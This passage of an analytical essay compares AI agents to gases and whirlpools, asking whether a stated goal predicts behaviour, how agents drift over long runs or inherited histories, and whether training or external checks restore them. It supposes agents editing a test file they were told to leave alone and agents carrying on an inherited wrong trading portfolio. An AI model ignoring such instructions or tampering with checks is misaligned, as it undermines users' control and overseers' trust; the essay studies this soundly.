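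Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could add no more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 when it used written reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

The reasoning models may have resisted bad histories partly by ignoring them, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. A coding agent can't ignore its history, because it needs to know what it has already changed. In the trading simulation, some models with reasoning identified the right goal but didn't correct the portfolio they had inherited.

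### "Has this goal" as a summary

People often use an agent's goal to predict what it will do without knowing the details, as an engineer uses the pressure of a gas. If "this agent has the goal of leaving the test file alone" were a closed macroscopic description, we could predict whether the agent will do so without knowing anything else about its input.

Suppose an agent leaves a test file unchanged in 95% of runs when the user writes "leave the test file alone", and in 70% when the user writes "the test file is out of scope". The goal is the same, but the wording also helps predict the agent's behaviour, so a description that includes only the goal is not closed. If both wordings are equally common, the average of 82.5% is correct for the whole set of runs but wrong for each wording.

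Adding the wording to the summary may not be enough, because the agent's behaviour may also depend on where the rule appears in the input and on what the agent did earlier. A summary that included all of this would be almost as long as the transcript.

The figures in this example are invented, but real agents have the same problem. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested succeeded less often after a harmless rewording, though most of the newest models showed modest improvement. The inherited trading runs resemble Kovacs's experiment with glass, in which two samples had the same pressure, volume and temperature but different histories. Agents with the same stated goal invested differently depending on whose run they continued. GPT-5.1 passed this test, so the stated goal was a much better summary for that model than for the others.

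METR's time horizon is also an incomplete summary. It predicts a model's average success on tasks of a given length, but if GPT-5 always passes one two-hour task and always fails another, anyone who knows which of the two it is attempting can predict the result far more accurately than the average does.

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that short descriptions are easy to find even for the internal mechanisms of language models. They quote Anthropic researchers who concluded that a faithful account of a model's mechanisms apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A complicated mechanism can still produce simple behaviour, as gas molecules do, so this doesn't rule out a short description of the agent. But someone would have to find one and test it on agents with different wordings and histories.

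### What stays constant and what flows through

A sealed, insulated gas keeps its energy because energy is conserved, but no similar law keeps a sentence in a transcript. Compaction can drop the sentence, and an agent can leave it out when handing work to another agent. Miehling and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which one agent sets a subgoal for a second, which sets another for a third. The longer the chain, the less the person's original request constrains the next subgoal.

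The weights stay fixed during a run, but every agent built on the same model shares them, so they can't store one particular agent's goal. A system prompt that the software sends unchanged with every request is closer to a conserved quantity, but engineers have to arrange this, and the model's response to the same text can still change.

The whirlpool is a better comparison in one respect, because some behaviour depends on a continuing supply of text. The agent Paul usually stopped acting as Paul when its scaffold stopped repeating its description, and it resumed when the description returned.

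The Strix post's experiments support the comparison only weakly. In the first, GPT-4o-mini followed an open-ended prompt for 30 rounds, and the post counts 47% of the run as collapsed into repetition. Adding a description of an identity reduced this to 34%. In the next experiment, the collapse rates were 47% to 49% with either 651 lines of memory from a real agent or a four-line invented persona. Both texts changed what the model wrote about, and the post concludes that identity text shapes the collapse instead of preventing it.

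A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, kept producing varied output for 30 rounds whether it received identity text every ten rounds, every twenty or not at all, whereas a whirlpool dies away without new water. The post suggests that models which send each token through only some of their parts resist repetition better, but the models it compares also differed in training and size. It also contradicts itself on the physics, describing repetitive output both as a low-entropy state and as the maximum-entropy state that a closed system approaches.

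A whirlpool also needs its supply of water because friction keeps slowing it down. An agent's notes don't wear out in this way. An operator can stop an agent for a month and restart it from the same transcript and weights, and the model will assign the same probabilities to its next token, apart from small rounding differences. The agent's supply must also contain the right text, whereas almost any water will sustain a whirlpool. If the scaffold delivers someone else's instructions just as regularly, it may just as reliably produce a different agent.

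### Can training supply the restoring force?

Training could still put a restoring tendency in an agent's weights. If developers include runs in training that have already gone wrong and reward the agent for getting back on track, reinforcement learning makes the recovering actions more likely. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models show that training can at least remove the pull of earlier errors on a simple task. The work on the Assistant Axis also found that a model can return to its default character after leaving it, though an agent may need to return to a particular user's goal instead.

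The forces between atoms work the same way in every part of a piece of iron, but a tendency trained into a model in one kind of situation may have no effect in another. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on household tasks. When they renamed and merged its tools, it did worse than the same model without the training. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, repaired bugs about as well in other developers' scaffolds as in Claude Code.

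Both results concern skill with tools, not whether an agent returns to its task after drifting. An agent could handle unfamiliar tools well at the start of a run and still copy its own earlier mistakes after 500 steps. To measure recovery, testers would have to make agents drift in situations unlike their training and count how many return to the task without help.

### Where the comparison holds

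Averaging makes the number of failures predictable across many separate runs. If an operator gives an agent 10,000 short, unrelated jobs and each has a 1% chance of failing, about 100 will fail, usually give or take 10 or 20. The operator can plan for that number without knowing which jobs will fail, much as an engineer can rely on the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. The prediction breaks down if the failures share a cause, such as a model update that affects every run at once.

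An agent can also have a real restoring force if it keeps receiving a signal that identifies the right state. For example, a browser test that fails whenever a button is broken gives a coding agent a reason to return to that fault, whatever the agent wrote in its last ten messages. The agent's own history can't do this reliably, because it makes the agent more likely to repeat past mistakes as well as past successes.

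Closed descriptions also exist, mostly where someone has designed them. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant microscopic details. A programmer, for example, can predict what a program will do without following the electrons in the chip. Schuurmans made a language model predictable in the same way by restricting it to 29 prompts and checking its answer to each. A rule check outside the model makes a single fact predictable. If the software rejects every possible way of changing the test file, anyone can predict that the file will be the same tomorrow, regardless of how the user worded the request or what the agent has come to regard as its goal.
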